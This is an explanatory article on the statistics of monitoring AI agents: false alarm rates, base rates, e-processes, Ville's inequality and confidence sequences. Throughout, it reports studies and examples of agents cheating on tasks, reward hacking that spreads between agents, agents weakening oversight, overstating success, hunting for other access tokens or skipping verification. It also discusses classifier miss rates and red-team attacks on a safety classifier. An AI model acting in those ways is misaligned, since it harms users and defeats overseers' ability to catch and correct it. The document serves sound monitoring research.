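# Statistical guarantees for monitoring AI agents whose data arrive sequentially and adaptively

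## What should a monitor of an AI agent guarantee, and why is that hard?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions. It runs a command, edits a file or fetches a web page, then uses the result to choose its next action. The trajectory is the ordered record of one run, from the user's prompt through every action and result. Companies now let agents work for hours without a person approving each action, and many run a second program, called a monitor, alongside the agent. The monitor reads the trajectory as it unfolds and decides at each step whether to raise an alarm, which may end the run, block a single action or call in a person.

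A statistical guarantee for a monitor is a proven limit on how often it makes mistakes. The mathematics comes mainly from two fields that predate AI agents. Sequential analysis, which dates from the 1940s, deals with tests on data that arrive one piece at a time. Conformal prediction uses a collection of past cases to bound the error on the next case, without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution. Every such guarantee depends on an assumption about where the data come from. These assumptions are harder to justify for agents because agents produce much of their own data. For example, what an agent reads at step ten depends on what it did at step nine.

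### Scores, alarms and error rates

Most monitors begin with a score. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple design in which a separate model reads everything so far and estimates how likely the output is to be safe. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where this score falls below a fixed threshold. Whether the trajectory is good or bad depends on the whole trajectory, so nobody knows this while the run is still going.

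Four quantities describe how well such a monitor works, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

- The false alarm rate is the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm on a trajectory that is in fact good.
- Power is the probability that it raises an alarm on a trajectory that is in fact bad.
- Detection delay is the fraction of the steps that have gone by when the alarm comes, averaged over the bad trajectories that the monitor catches.
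- The share of false alarms is the proportion of all alarms that fall on good trajectories.

A monitor can be treated as a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis (the claim the test tries to refute) is that the agent is behaving acceptably. The false alarm rate is the probability of rejecting that claim when it is true. The usual guarantee is a limit on this rate, but it is of little use on its own. A monitor that ignores the trajectory and raises an alarm on a random 5% of runs has a false alarm rate of exactly 5%, but its power, the probability of raising an alarm when the agent is misbehaving, is also 5%.

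Smaller versions of this gap occur in practice. Schirmer and colleagues monitored a small language model as it solved mathematics problems, with the permitted false alarm rate set near 30%. Monitors caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions when their scores came from a model trained to grade solution steps. The same monitors caught about half when the scores came from the solving model's confidence in its own words, which takes almost no computation. More elaborate monitors caught more wrong solutions than a simple threshold did, but much later; the threshold typically raised its alarm about halfway through a solution. Delay also makes a weak monitor look better than it is, because it leaves out the bad runs that the monitor missed.

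The share of alarms that are false depends on how common bad trajectories are, which is not a property of the monitor. Suppose 0.8% of 10,000 trajectories are bad, and a monitor flags 80% of the bad ones (its power) and 5% of the good ones (its false alarm rate). It flags 64 of the 80 bad trajectories and 496 of the 9,920 good ones, so only 64 of its 560 alarms, about 11%, are right. In general, with base rate b, power w and false alarm rate a, the share of alarms that are right is bw / (bw + (1 − b)a).

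The 0.8% figure comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. It lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. To measure misbehaviour in ordinary use, Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions. In a public collection of sessions, 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent weakening review or oversight without permission. In coding sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, the rate was 0.0% for that behaviour and 0.1% for severe cases of overstated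 success.

The same monitor, with its 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, would perform very differently across these populations:

| Base rate | Where it was measured | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Overstated success, Transluce sessions (Zhang) | 1.6% |
| 0.8% | Cheating, GPT-6.2 Astra (Gray Swan) | 11% |
| 1.9% | Weakened oversight, public sessions (Zhang) | 24% |
| 8.0% | Cheating, Gemini 4 Neon (Gray Swan) | 58% |
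| 62.8% | Cheating, Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal) | 96% |

Nobody knows these base rates precisely. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, for which Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Across that interval, the share of alarms that are correct ranges from 16% to 58%. The monitor in the worked example flags 5.6% of all trajectories when 0.8% are bad, so counting its alarms would overestimate the base rate sevenfold. A cautious monitor undercounts instead. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) repeatedly adjusted its monitor to reduce false positives, so AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

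With a base rate of 0.8% and power still at 80%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.65% for half of the alarms to be correct. Large deployments need an even lower rate. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them on deliberate tests by staff. Even if all of those alerts were false, there would be at most one false alert of that severity per ten thousand trajectories. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, which is some evidence of power, but only for the kind of misbehaviour that people notice.

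### The cost of looking after every step

A monitor that checks after every step has more chances to raise a false alarm than one that checks only once, at the end of a run. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checks is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With 100 checks, it is above 99%.

Looks at a single trajectory are rarely independent, since each one includes all the earlier data, so the total probability of a false alarm climbs more slowly than it would with independent looks, but it still climbs. An ordinary significance test, repeated for long enough on accumulating data, will eventually reject a true null hypothesis. Statisticians have known this since at least the 1940s, and Francis Anscombe called the practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion". In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid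 Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2023) recount the case of a well-known psychology study that found benefits from "power posing". The lead author later disavowed the finding, and gave as one reason that the team had run about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, checking for an effect along the way.

For agents, the same arithmetic makes a monitor's error rate per trajectory higher than its error rate per action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier reviews risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in real internal use, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, in a sample of 10,000, and let through 17% of dangerous ones, in a sample of only 52. If errors were independent, a harmless session with 100 reviewed actions would have a 33% chance of at least one wrong block.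 Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, contained a block, but that figure includes correct blocks as well as wrong ones.

A useful guarantee has to cover the whole trajectory by limiting the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm on a good run, however many times it checks. Tests with this property are called anytime-valid, and most rely on e-processes, which are running measures of evidence that stay valid whenever monitoring stops. It is harder to guarantee power (the probability of catching a bad run) or the share of alarms that are false. These depend on what bad runs look like and how often they occur, neither of which can be learned from good runs.

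### Exchangeability and the rank of a new score

Setting a threshold requires some idea of what normal looks like, which usually comes from a calibration set of past labelled data. The new case then has to be comparable with the old ones. The standard way to make this precise is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the data is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards from a shuffled deck, although each card dealt changes what is left. Data with a trend are not exchangeable, because if scores rise over the months, a rising sequence is more likely than the same numbers in reverse. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) warns against a common misunderstanding of the term "distribution-free". Standard conformal methods are distribution-free in that they work for any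 shape of distribution, but this gives no protection when the distribution changes between calibration and use.

An invented example shows what exchangeability makes possible. Suppose a model predicts from the prompt how many minutes a run will take. For nine past runs that reviewers judged good, the predictions were off by 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 15 minutes. These errors serve as nonconformity scores, which measure how unusual each run is relative to the model's predictions. Then a tenth run finishes, and its prediction is off by 14 minutes.

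Suppose we know the ten errors but not the order in which they came. If the tenth run is good, and exchangeable with the other nine, then all 10! orderings are equally likely. Any given error comes last in 9! of them, so it has a one in ten chance of being the newest. The newest error therefore has a 10% chance of being the largest of the ten and a 20% chance of being among the largest two. This holds however the errors are distributed, as long as there are no ties.

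The conformal p-value expresses this rank as a fraction. Its numerator is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score, and its denominator is one plus the total number of calibration scores. For the error of 14 minutes, only the score of 15 is at least as large, so the p-value is 2/10. For an error of an hour, it would be 1/10. Under the null hypothesis, the probability that the p-value is at or below any chosen level is at most that level, so a monitor that sounds an alarm at 0.1 or below has a false alarm rate of at most 10%. With nine calibration scores, the p-value is never below 1/10, so an alarm set at 5% would never sound. A 5% alarm requires at least 19 calibration scores, and the rate of 0.65% from the earlier example requires at least 154.

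The same ranks yield a prediction set, a range of values that contains an unknown outcome with a chosen probability. It includes every value whose p-value is above the chosen error level. If the model predicts 40 minutes for the next run, the 90% set runs from 25 to 55 minutes, the prediction plus or minus the largest of the nine past errors. The 80% set uses the second-largest error and runs from 28 to 52 minutes. A 95% set would have to include every possible duration, for the same reason that nine scores cannot support a 5% alarm.

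These guarantees are marginal, meaning they hold on average over calibration sets and cases, not for each one. Suppose runs are independent and an alarm sounds whenever a new error exceeds all nine calibration errors. The average false alarm rate is then 10%. But there is a 13% chance (0.8 to the power of 9) that all nine calibration errors fall in the lower four fifths of the distribution, which makes the true rate for that threshold higher than 20%. The rate can also be high on difficult prompts if it is low enough on easy ones to keep the average at 10%.

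### Three feedback loops

Agents upset the comparison between old and new data in three ways, and each of them breaks a different assumption.

Within a single run, an agent's action changes what it observes next, which creates an action loop. Anthropic describes one agent that met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens, and another that failed a deployment check and tried again with a flag to skip verification. In both cases the suspicious step was a response to the step before it, and the steps would make little sense in another order. The action loop therefore breaks both exchangeability between steps and the independence that the 64% calculation assumed. Prinster and colleagues point out that letting a model choose its next data point shifts the distribution, and that such shifts can accumulate until standard methods fail.

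Whole trajectories can still be exchangeable, even when the steps within each one depend on each other. If an unchanged agent starts every run afresh, on prompts from the same source, then its complete runs are like draws from one distribution. Schirmer and colleagues rely on this when they calibrate on complete sequences and assume that these are exchangeable with the sequences in deployment.

A learning loop, in which the agent or the people who run it learn from earlier trajectories, breaks exchangeability. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. On a new problem, with nothing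 in the shared record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Exchangeability would require a cheat followed by nine honest runs to be as likely as nine honest runs followed by a cheat, which is not the case when early cheats make later ones more likely.

The false alarm rate concerns only honest runs, so how much this harms it depends on how those runs change. If cheating spreads but honest runs look as they did before, a threshold set from past honest runs still works, though power and the share of alarms that are correct will change. But honest agents may also read a teammate's cheat and discuss it. If that makes their runs look more suspicious, the old threshold will produce too many false alarms.

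People also make an agent's future runs depend on its past ones when they retrain it or rewrite its instructions after reading those past runs. They may also change the monitor. After the safety company Apollo Research shared a set of successful attacks on the Claude Code classifier, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. But scores from the old classifier can't be used to calibrate the new one.

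Finally, in an alarm loop, the monitor's alarm changes what happens next. Anthropic explains that when the Claude Code classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer path, and it usually tries something else. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control passes to a person. Trajectories recorded with the monitor off contain no such retries. The alarm loop violates the assumption that the monitor only observes, so that the choice of threshold does not affect the data.

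The damage depends on the response to an alarm. If the first alarm ends the run, and the agent does not behave differently because it expects to be watched, then everything before the alarm happens as it would have without a monitor, and a false alarm rate measured on unmonitored runs still applies. If the run continues after a block, that rate applies only to the first block. However, ending the run makes it impossible to observe how it would have turned out. The trajectories that looked most suspicious are therefore the most likely to lack a reliable label, and the next calibration set has to leave them out.

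## How can a monitor look after every step without raising more false alarms?

A monitor can keep repeated checks from adding false alarms by tracking a running total of evidence that, on average, does not rise from one step to the next while the agent behaves acceptably. Such a total is unlikely ever to become large, however often the monitor checks it. The usual way to build one is testing by betting, which measures the evidence against a hypothesis by how much money someone could have won by betting against it.

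### Betting against the null hypothesis

Imagine a gambler who doubts the null hypothesis and starts with a wealth of 1. Before each step of a trajectory, the gambler bets on what will happen, at odds that are fair or unfavourable if the null hypothesis is true. After the step, the gambler puts all the resulting wealth into the next bet, so the payoffs multiply. A large wealth is evidence against the null hypothesis, because the gambler would be unlikely to win much if it were true.

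Suppose a classifier reads each action of a coding agent and flags the suspicious ones. The null hypothesis is that each step has at most a 10% chance of a flag, given everything that has happened so far. The gambler suspects the chance is 30%. A flag is three times as likely at 30% as at 10%, so it multiplies the gambler's wealth by 3. A clean step has a 70% chance if the flag rate is 30% and a 90% chance if it is 10%, so it multiplies the wealth by 7/9.

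If the chance of a flag is p, the average factor is 3p + (7/9)(1 − p), which equals 7/9 + (20/9)p. This is 1 at p = 10% and less than 1 at any lower p, so the bet is fair or unfavourable whenever the null hypothesis is true.

Now suppose the first four steps are flag, flag, clean, flag. The wealth goes from 1 to 3, 9, 7 and then 21. A monitor with a permitted false alarm rate of α raises its alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α. For α = 0.05 that threshold is 20, so the monitor raises its alarm at the fourth step.

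Suppose each step of a good agent has an independent 10% chance of a flag. An ordinary binomial test of the same null hypothesis, repeated after every step at the 5% level, raises a false alarm within 20 steps on 9.1% of runs, compared with 2.1% for the betting monitor. In longer runs, the repeated test's false alarm rate approaches 100%, while the betting monitor's never exceeds 5%. The tradeoff is that the betting monitor requires more evidence at each look. At step 20, it needs six flags, while the repeated test needs only five.

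### Ville's inequality

The 5% limit comes from Ville's inequality. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

To prove this, suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. Each step then either leaves the wealth unchanged or multiplies it by a factor that averages at most 1 given the past, so the expected wealth after n steps is still at most 1. Let p be the probability that the wealth reaches 1/α within those n steps. Runs that reach 1/α end with at least that much, and wealth is never negative in the others, so the expected wealth is at least p/α. Therefore p/α is at most 1, and p is at most α. This bound holds for runs of any length because n was arbitrary.

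The proof does not require the steps to be independent. One flag can make another more likely, and the agent can react to what it has just seen, as long as the chance of a flag at each step, given the past, never exceeds 10%.

The true false alarm rate is usually a little below α, because the wealth tends to jump past the threshold. For example, three flags in a row take it from 9 to 27. Ramdas and colleagues call the inequality "quite tight" in practice and the effect of this overshoot minor.

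A wrong figure in the null hypothesis does more damage. If good agents really have a 12% chance of a flag at each step, every bet slightly favours the gambler, and the limit on the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 11%. At 15%, it rises to about 33%. Both limits come from Ville's inequality. At a flag chance of 12%, the wealth raised to the power 0.729 is a fair game again, and the probability that it ever reaches the alarm level of 20^0.729, or 8.9, is at most 1/8.9. The 10% in the null hypothesis should therefore be a safe upper limit on the flag chance for good agents rather than a best guess.

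### From Ville to e-values

Jean Ville published the inequality in his 1939 thesis. According to *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024), he wanted to expose flaws in Richard von Mises's theory of probability and was not thinking about statistical tests.

Abraham Wald founded sequential analysis in 1945 with a test that tracks the same kind of wealth but has two thresholds. The test rejects the null hypothesis if the wealth reaches the upper threshold and accepts it if the wealth falls to the lower one. Ramdas and Wang simulated a version designed to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time. The best test with a fixed number of tosses needs 280 to keep both error rates at 5%. Wald's test needed an average of 138 when the coin was fair and 139 when it was biased, with slightly lower error rates. When the coin landed heads 55% of the time, which neither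 hypothesis allowed for, the average rose to 235 and both tests had a power of about one half. Looking after every step can reduce the amount of data needed, provided the test accounts for the repeated looks.

Wald chose the stopping rule in advance. Herbert Robbins and colleagues later developed tests that let the user stop at any time, but these remained a small specialty until about 2017. Several groups arrived at similar tools under different names, and in a 2020 video call five of the researchers settled on the term "e-value". Glenn Shafer argued in a 2021 article that scientists should report evidence as the result of a bet. A survey by Ramdas and colleagues drew the results together in 2023. Engineers now use the same tools on AI systems. For example, *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) uses them to choose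 a trained model's settings with fewer labelled examples.

### Information and stopping

An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1. In betting terms, it is the payoff of a ticket that costs 1. The factor of 3 or 7/9 is an e-value, and so is the wealth after any fixed number of steps.

The meaning of "given the past" depends on what the gambler knows. A filtration is the growing body of information available at each time, and a bet is fair only relative to a stated filtration. Suppose the classifier flags 10% of steps, independently of the earlier flags, but the agent writes a plan before it acts, and the plan reveals which steps will be flagged. A gambler who knows only the past flags cannot expect to profit. A gambler who reads the plan can bet only on the steps that will be flagged, which multiplies the gambler's money by 3 on a tenth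 of the steps and leaves it unchanged on the rest. The average factor is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, which is above 1, so the guarantee fails. A monitor may use the plan to choose its bets only if the 10% limit also holds given the plan.

A stopping time is a rule for when to stop that uses only the information in the filtration up to that point. "Stop at the third flag" is a stopping time, but "stop just before the first flag" is one only if the information available before the flag shows that it is coming.

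When the chance of a flag is exactly 10%, the gambler's wealth is a test martingale, a nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 and on average doesn't change at each step. When the chance is lower, the wealth falls on average and is called a test supermartingale. By the optional stopping theorem, the expected wealth in both cases is at most 1 at every stopping time. A running statistic with this property is an e-process.

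An e-process remains valid when people stop or continue for any reason based on information in the filtration. A reviewer who ends a run with a wealth of 7 can start the next run at 7 instead of 1, as long as the same null hypothesis applies and the new bets are fair given the old data. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) applies this idea to economic incentives, using the example of a regulator that charges a drug company a fee to run a trial and rewards it according to the results. The paper proves that a company with an ineffective drug cannot expect a profit, no matter when it chooses to stop, if and only if the final reward divided by the fee is an e-process.

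Ville's inequality allows an alarm the first time the wealth reaches 20, even if the wealth falls afterwards. But the highest wealth so far is not an e-process, so a report that gives it as the strength of the evidence exaggerates. Chugg and colleagues describe functions that correct for this. One takes the square root of the peak wealth and subtracts 1, so a peak of 100 counts as 9.

### Why e-processes go beyond a single game

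Some null hypotheses allow no useful bet. Suppose the null hypothesis says only that the steps are independent and all have the same unknown chance of a flag. A bet must then be fair or unfavourable for every possible value of that chance. The chance could be close to 100%, so the bet cannot pay more than 1 for a flag. It could also be close to zero, so the bet cannot pay more than 1 for a clean step either, and the gambler's wealth can never rise.

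The solution is to play a separate game against each chance of a flag that the null hypothesis allows, all on the same data, and report the lowest wealth among them. If the null hypothesis is true, one of these games is against the true chance, and the reported wealth never exceeds the wealth in that game, so Ville's inequality still holds. The reported wealth is an e-process, although it is not the wealth from any single fair game. Ramdas and colleagues explain that every e-process has this structure, in that for each distribution the null hypothesis allows, some test martingale stays at or above the e-process.

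Universal inference is a general way to build such an e-process. It divides one probability of the data so far by another. For the numerator, the gambler predicts each step from the earlier ones and multiplies the probabilities given to what happened. The denominator is the highest probability that any distribution in the null hypothesis gives to the same data in hindsight. If the null hypothesis is true, the denominator is at least as large as the probability under the true distribution, so the ratio cannot exceed the wealth in the game against that distribution.

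Suppose a monitor records five clean steps followed by five flags. The gambler expects streaks and gives probability 1/2 to the first outcome, then 90% to each step matching the one before. The data contain eight repeats and one switch, so the numerator is 0.5 × 0.9^8 × 0.1, or about 0.0215. The constant flag probability that best fits the ten steps is 50%, so the denominator is 0.5^10, or 1/1024. The ratio is about 22, enough for an alarm at the 5% level. The drawback is that the monitor has to recompute the denominator after each step, and finding the best-fitting distribution can be hard when the null hypothesis is complicated.

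Every monitor with a guaranteed false alarm rate fits this framework. If a monitor has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, we can define a quantity that is 0 before the alarm and 20 afterwards. When any alarm would be false, the expected value of this quantity at any stopping time is at most 0.05 × 20 = 1, so it is an e-process.

That e-process is uninformative until the alarm sounds. Ram and Ramdas (2026) show in *Optimal sequential tests yield log-optimal e-processes* that a family of tests can produce a better one. They run tests at increasingly strict levels, such as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and add a set amount to a total whenever a test rejects. If each test is about as fast as possible for its level, and the amounts nearly double from one level to the next, the total grows at the best possible rate in the long run. If the amounts are equal, its exponential growth rate is zero.

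### Which bet grows fastest

Ville's inequality limits false alarms for any fair bet, even one that never makes money, so it doesn't guarantee any power to detect a bad agent. For this reason, Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) treat validity and efficiency as separate properties in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*. Efficiency depends on how well the bet matches what a bad agent does.

In the example, every bet that is exactly fair at 10% pays r/0.1 for a flag and (1 − r)/0.9 for a clean step, for some number r. Choosing a bet therefore amounts to choosing the alternative hypothesis that the chance of a flag is r. Each payoff is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the outcome under the alternative divided by its probability under the null hypothesis.

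Maximising the expected wealth leads to ruin. If the chance of a flag really is 30%, the highest expected wealth comes from staking everything on a flag, which multiplies the wealth by 10 if the step is flagged and by 0 if it is clean. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm". The average factor is 3, compared with 1.44 for the bet on 30%, but the first clean step reduces the wealth to zero, and no later evidence can raise it again. The probability of surviving ten steps is about six in a million.

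A better aim is to maximise the expected logarithm of the wealth, as John Kelly proposed in 1956. Payoffs multiply, so their logarithms add up, and over a long run of similar steps the logarithm of the wealth grows at close to its average rate per step. If the true chance of a flag is q, that rate is

q ln(r/0.1) + (1 − q) ln((1 − r)/0.9),

which is largest when r = q. The best bet is the likelihood ratio for the alternative that is actually true.

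The same holds for data other than flags. Let L be the likelihood ratio between one alternative and one null distribution, and let E be any other e-value. The expected value of E/L under the alternative equals the expected value of E under the null, which is at most 1. Since an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, E cannot have a higher expected logarithm than L under the alternative, so statisticians call L log-optimal. Its growth rate is the relative entropy between the two distributions, a standard measure of how easy they are to tell apart from data. Leo Breiman showed in 1961 that, for high thresholds, maximising the expected logarithm also comes close to minimising the average time to reach the threshold.

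If the alternative is wrong, the false alarm guarantee still holds, but the wealth grows more slowly. The table shows the typical factor by which the wealth changes at each step, for the bet on 30% and for the best possible bet.

| True chance of a flag | Bet on 30% | Best bet |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.952 | 1.012 |
| 20% | 1.019 | 1.045 |
| 30% | 1.166 | 1.166 |
| 50% | 1.528 | 1.667 |

Betting on a 30% flag rate does little harm if the true rate is 50%. At 20%, the wealth would typically take about 160 steps to reach 20, compared with 67 for the best bet. At 15%, the null hypothesis is false but the wealth still shrinks, because the bet on 30% gains only when the flag rate is above 18.6%. Some of these agents set off the alarm through an early cluster of flags, but at most 33% do, by the same calculation that limited false alarms at this flag rate. The monitor therefore misses at least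 two thirds of them, however long it runs.

### Betting without knowing the alternative

People who build a monitor rarely know how often a bad agent will trigger flags. One solution, called the method of mixtures, is to divide the initial wealth among several bets and add up the results. It works because an average of e-values is itself an e-value, even when they all use the same data.

Suppose the gambler puts half the money on 20% and half on 50%. After flag, flag, clean, flag, the first half has grown by a factor of 7.1 and the second by a factor of 69.4, for a total wealth of 38.3. The total is always at least half of what the better bet would have earned alone, so splitting the money loses at most a factor of 2 over the whole run, not at each step. If the true chance is 20%, the mixture typically needs about 83 steps to reach a wealth of 20, roughly half as many as the bet on 30% needs.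 The gambler has to fix the shares before seeing the data, because putting all the money on the winner afterwards would be cheating.

Another solution is for the gambler to estimate the chance of a flag before each step, using only the earlier steps, and bet on that estimate. The bet is still fair because it does not use the outcome being bet on. If every step so far had a flag, the raw estimate is 100%, and a single clean step wipes out the gambler's wealth. Pulling the estimate slightly towards the middle prevents this. If the estimate falls below 10%, the gambler should not bet at all. A bet on 5%, for example, gains on clean steps, so it would make money from an agent that is flagged less often than the null hypothesis allows.

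*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) extends learned bets to any score between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's degree of suspicion. The null hypothesis is then that the expected score, given the past, is at most m. A score of X multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(X − m), where the gambler chooses λ, the size of the bet, from earlier data. With m = 0.1 and λ = 20/9, a score of 1 gives a factor of 3 and a score of 0 gives a factor of 7/9, as before. A score of 0.4 gives 1.67. The gambler can, for example, choose the λ that would have made the wealth grow fastest on the data so far.

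Ramdas and Wang compared several betting strategies for testing the null hypothesis that a mean was 0, using 500 normally distributed observations with a true mean of 0.3. Over 1,000 repetitions, wealth under the learned bets and under a mixture eventually grew at the same rate as that of a gambler who knew the true mean. Wealth grew more slowly under a fixed bet on a mean of 0.1 and under bets on randomly chosen means. However, these observations all came from one distribution. If an agent behaves well for a long time and then changes, a learned bet has less useful evidence to learn from, although its false alarm guarantee still holds.

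### Confidence sequences

The same games can estimate how often flags occur. The gambler plays one game against each possible flag rate, instead of only against 10%. At any time, the 95% confidence set consists of the rates against which the wealth has never reached 20. By Ville's inequality, the wealth in the game against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so there is at least a 95% chance that all the sets contain the true rate. Such a series of sets is called a confidence sequence. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has this guarantee only at a single sample size chosen in advance.

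In the running example, with three flags in four steps and a bet on 30%, the set of rates not ruled out runs from about 10.2% to 99.7%. Suppose the run continues and 30 of the first 100 steps have flags. The rates with a wealth below 20 then run from about 20% to 42%, compared with 21% to 40% for an ordinary 95% interval computed once on the same data. The range is this narrow because the guess of 30% happened to match the data. A bet on 50% would give a range of 12% to 53%, which is why learned bets and mixtures matter for estimation too.

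Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found in simulations that betting with learned bets gave narrower intervals than the standard methods, especially when the data varied little. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) describes the classic Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals as special cases of betting. The version described here assumes that the chance of a flag, given the past, is the same at every step. If an agent's flag rate drifts, there is no single rate for the sets to contain. Ramdas and colleagues describe confidence sequences that instead track the average of the expected values so far, which remains well defined when those values change.

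## Which claims can be tested while the agent chooses its own data?

A betting monitor keeps its false alarm guarantee while an agent chooses its own data, provided the null hypothesis limits the chance of a violation at each step, given everything that happened before it. If the null hypothesis is only that the average over many steps is limited, or that all steps are alike, the same bets can build up winnings even when the agent is behaving acceptably, so the guarantee can fail.

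### Limits on the next step

In the earlier example, the coding agent has a limit of 10% on the chance of a flag at each step, and the bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 3 after a flag and by 7/9 after a clean step. Suppose the chance of a flag is 10% when the agent codes and 2% when it writes documentation, and the agent switches to documentation for a while after every flag. The steps are then neither independent nor identically distributed. But the average factor is 1 on a coding step and 0.82 on a documentation step, so no step favours the gambler, and Ville's inequality still limits the chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20 to 5%. This would hold even if the agent could see the gambler's wealth and chose tasks to increase it, as long as no available task had more than a 10% chance of a flag.

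*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends describing language model workflows as a dependent process in which the distribution of each response is conditional on the prompt and the recorded history. Monitoring then relies on the recorded history, not the model's hidden internal state.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use the bet for scores between 0 and 1 to test whether a model's expected loss at each step, given the past, is at most ε. The data may change in any way over time. A rejection indicates that the expected loss exceeded ε at some step, but does not identify which one.

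In one experiment, Timans and colleagues monitored the errors of an outlier detector as a growing share of its images came from an unfamiliar source. With ε and the permitted false alarm rate both at 10%, a simple running average of the losses followed the true risk closely but raised many false alarms. The betting monitors stayed within the limit but reacted more slowly. To speed them up, Timans and colleagues used only the latest 50 losses. They warn that such a window makes false alarms more likely, and if old losses are also dropped from the wealth itself, Ville's inequality no longer covers the whole run. The proof therefore does not guarantee the low false alarm rate observed in this experiment.

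### Limits on an average

If the flag chance is 30% for the first 100 steps of a 300-step run and 0 for the rest, it averages exactly 10%, but the gambler's wealth still reaches 20 on more than 98% of runs. The proof of Ville's inequality fails at the first step because it requires an average factor of at most 1, and the average factor there is 13/9, or about 1.44.

Requiring the average flag chance so far to stay at or below 10% at every step does not help. A flag chance that cycles through 0, 0 and 30% meets this requirement. A gambler who places the same bet at every step is harmless here, because each cycle multiplies the gambler's wealth by an average of 7/9 × 7/9 × 13/9, or 0.87. But a gambler who learns the cycle can bet only on every third step, and would typically reach a wealth of 20 after about 20 cycles. Learned bets therefore destroy the guarantee when the limit is on the average,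 although they add power when it is on the next step's flag chance. If each step instead had an independent one-in-three chance of being a 30% step, and these steps could not be predicted from the record, the chance of a flag given the record would be 10% at every step, and learned bets would be fair again.

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) distinguishes the strong null that one forecaster is no better than another at any step from the weak null that it is no better on average. An e-process for the strong null can grow large even when the other forecaster is generally better.

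Testing an average requires a bet whose payoff depends on the flag chances only through their sum. Let X be 1 for a flag and 0 for a clean step, and let p be the chance of a flag given the past. A standard result called Hoeffding's lemma implies that, for any bet size λ, exp(λ(X − p) − λ²/8) has an average of at most 1. If λ is the same at every step, the product of these factors after t steps with k flags is

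exp(λ(k − sum of the p's) − tλ²/8).

If the average flag chance so far is at most 10%, the sum of the p's is at most 0.1t, so replacing the sum with 0.1t can only lower the result. This makes exp(λ(k − 0.1t) − tλ²/8) an e-process for the average, however the agent behaves. With λ = 0.5, it reaches 20 after 10 flags in 20 steps or 23 flags in 100. The bet against the next-step limit gets there after only 6 flags in 20 steps or 21 in 100. Part of the gap comes from Hoeffding's lemma, which allows for the largest possible variance. Methods that estimate the variance from the data can narrow the gap.

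A guarantee about the average chance of a violation per step is also weak when the agent decides how many steps to take, because harmless steps lower the average. If ten steps each have a 60% chance of a violation and the other 90 are harmless file reads, the average is only 6%.

The hypothesis that all steps are alike is even less useful. An agent that turns to documentation after every flag violates this hypothesis without ever exceeding 10%, so a test that rejects it has only detected that the agent adapts, which was already known.

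### Tracking the risk of a deployed model

Many changes in a model's data do not harm its performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore test only whether the model's errors have increased. Their null hypothesis is that the average expected loss since deployment has never exceeded the expected loss before deployment by more than a chosen tolerance.

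Neither quantity is known, so the method bounds both. Past labelled data give an upper confidence bound on the earlier loss, and a confidence sequence gives a lower bound on the average loss since deployment. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

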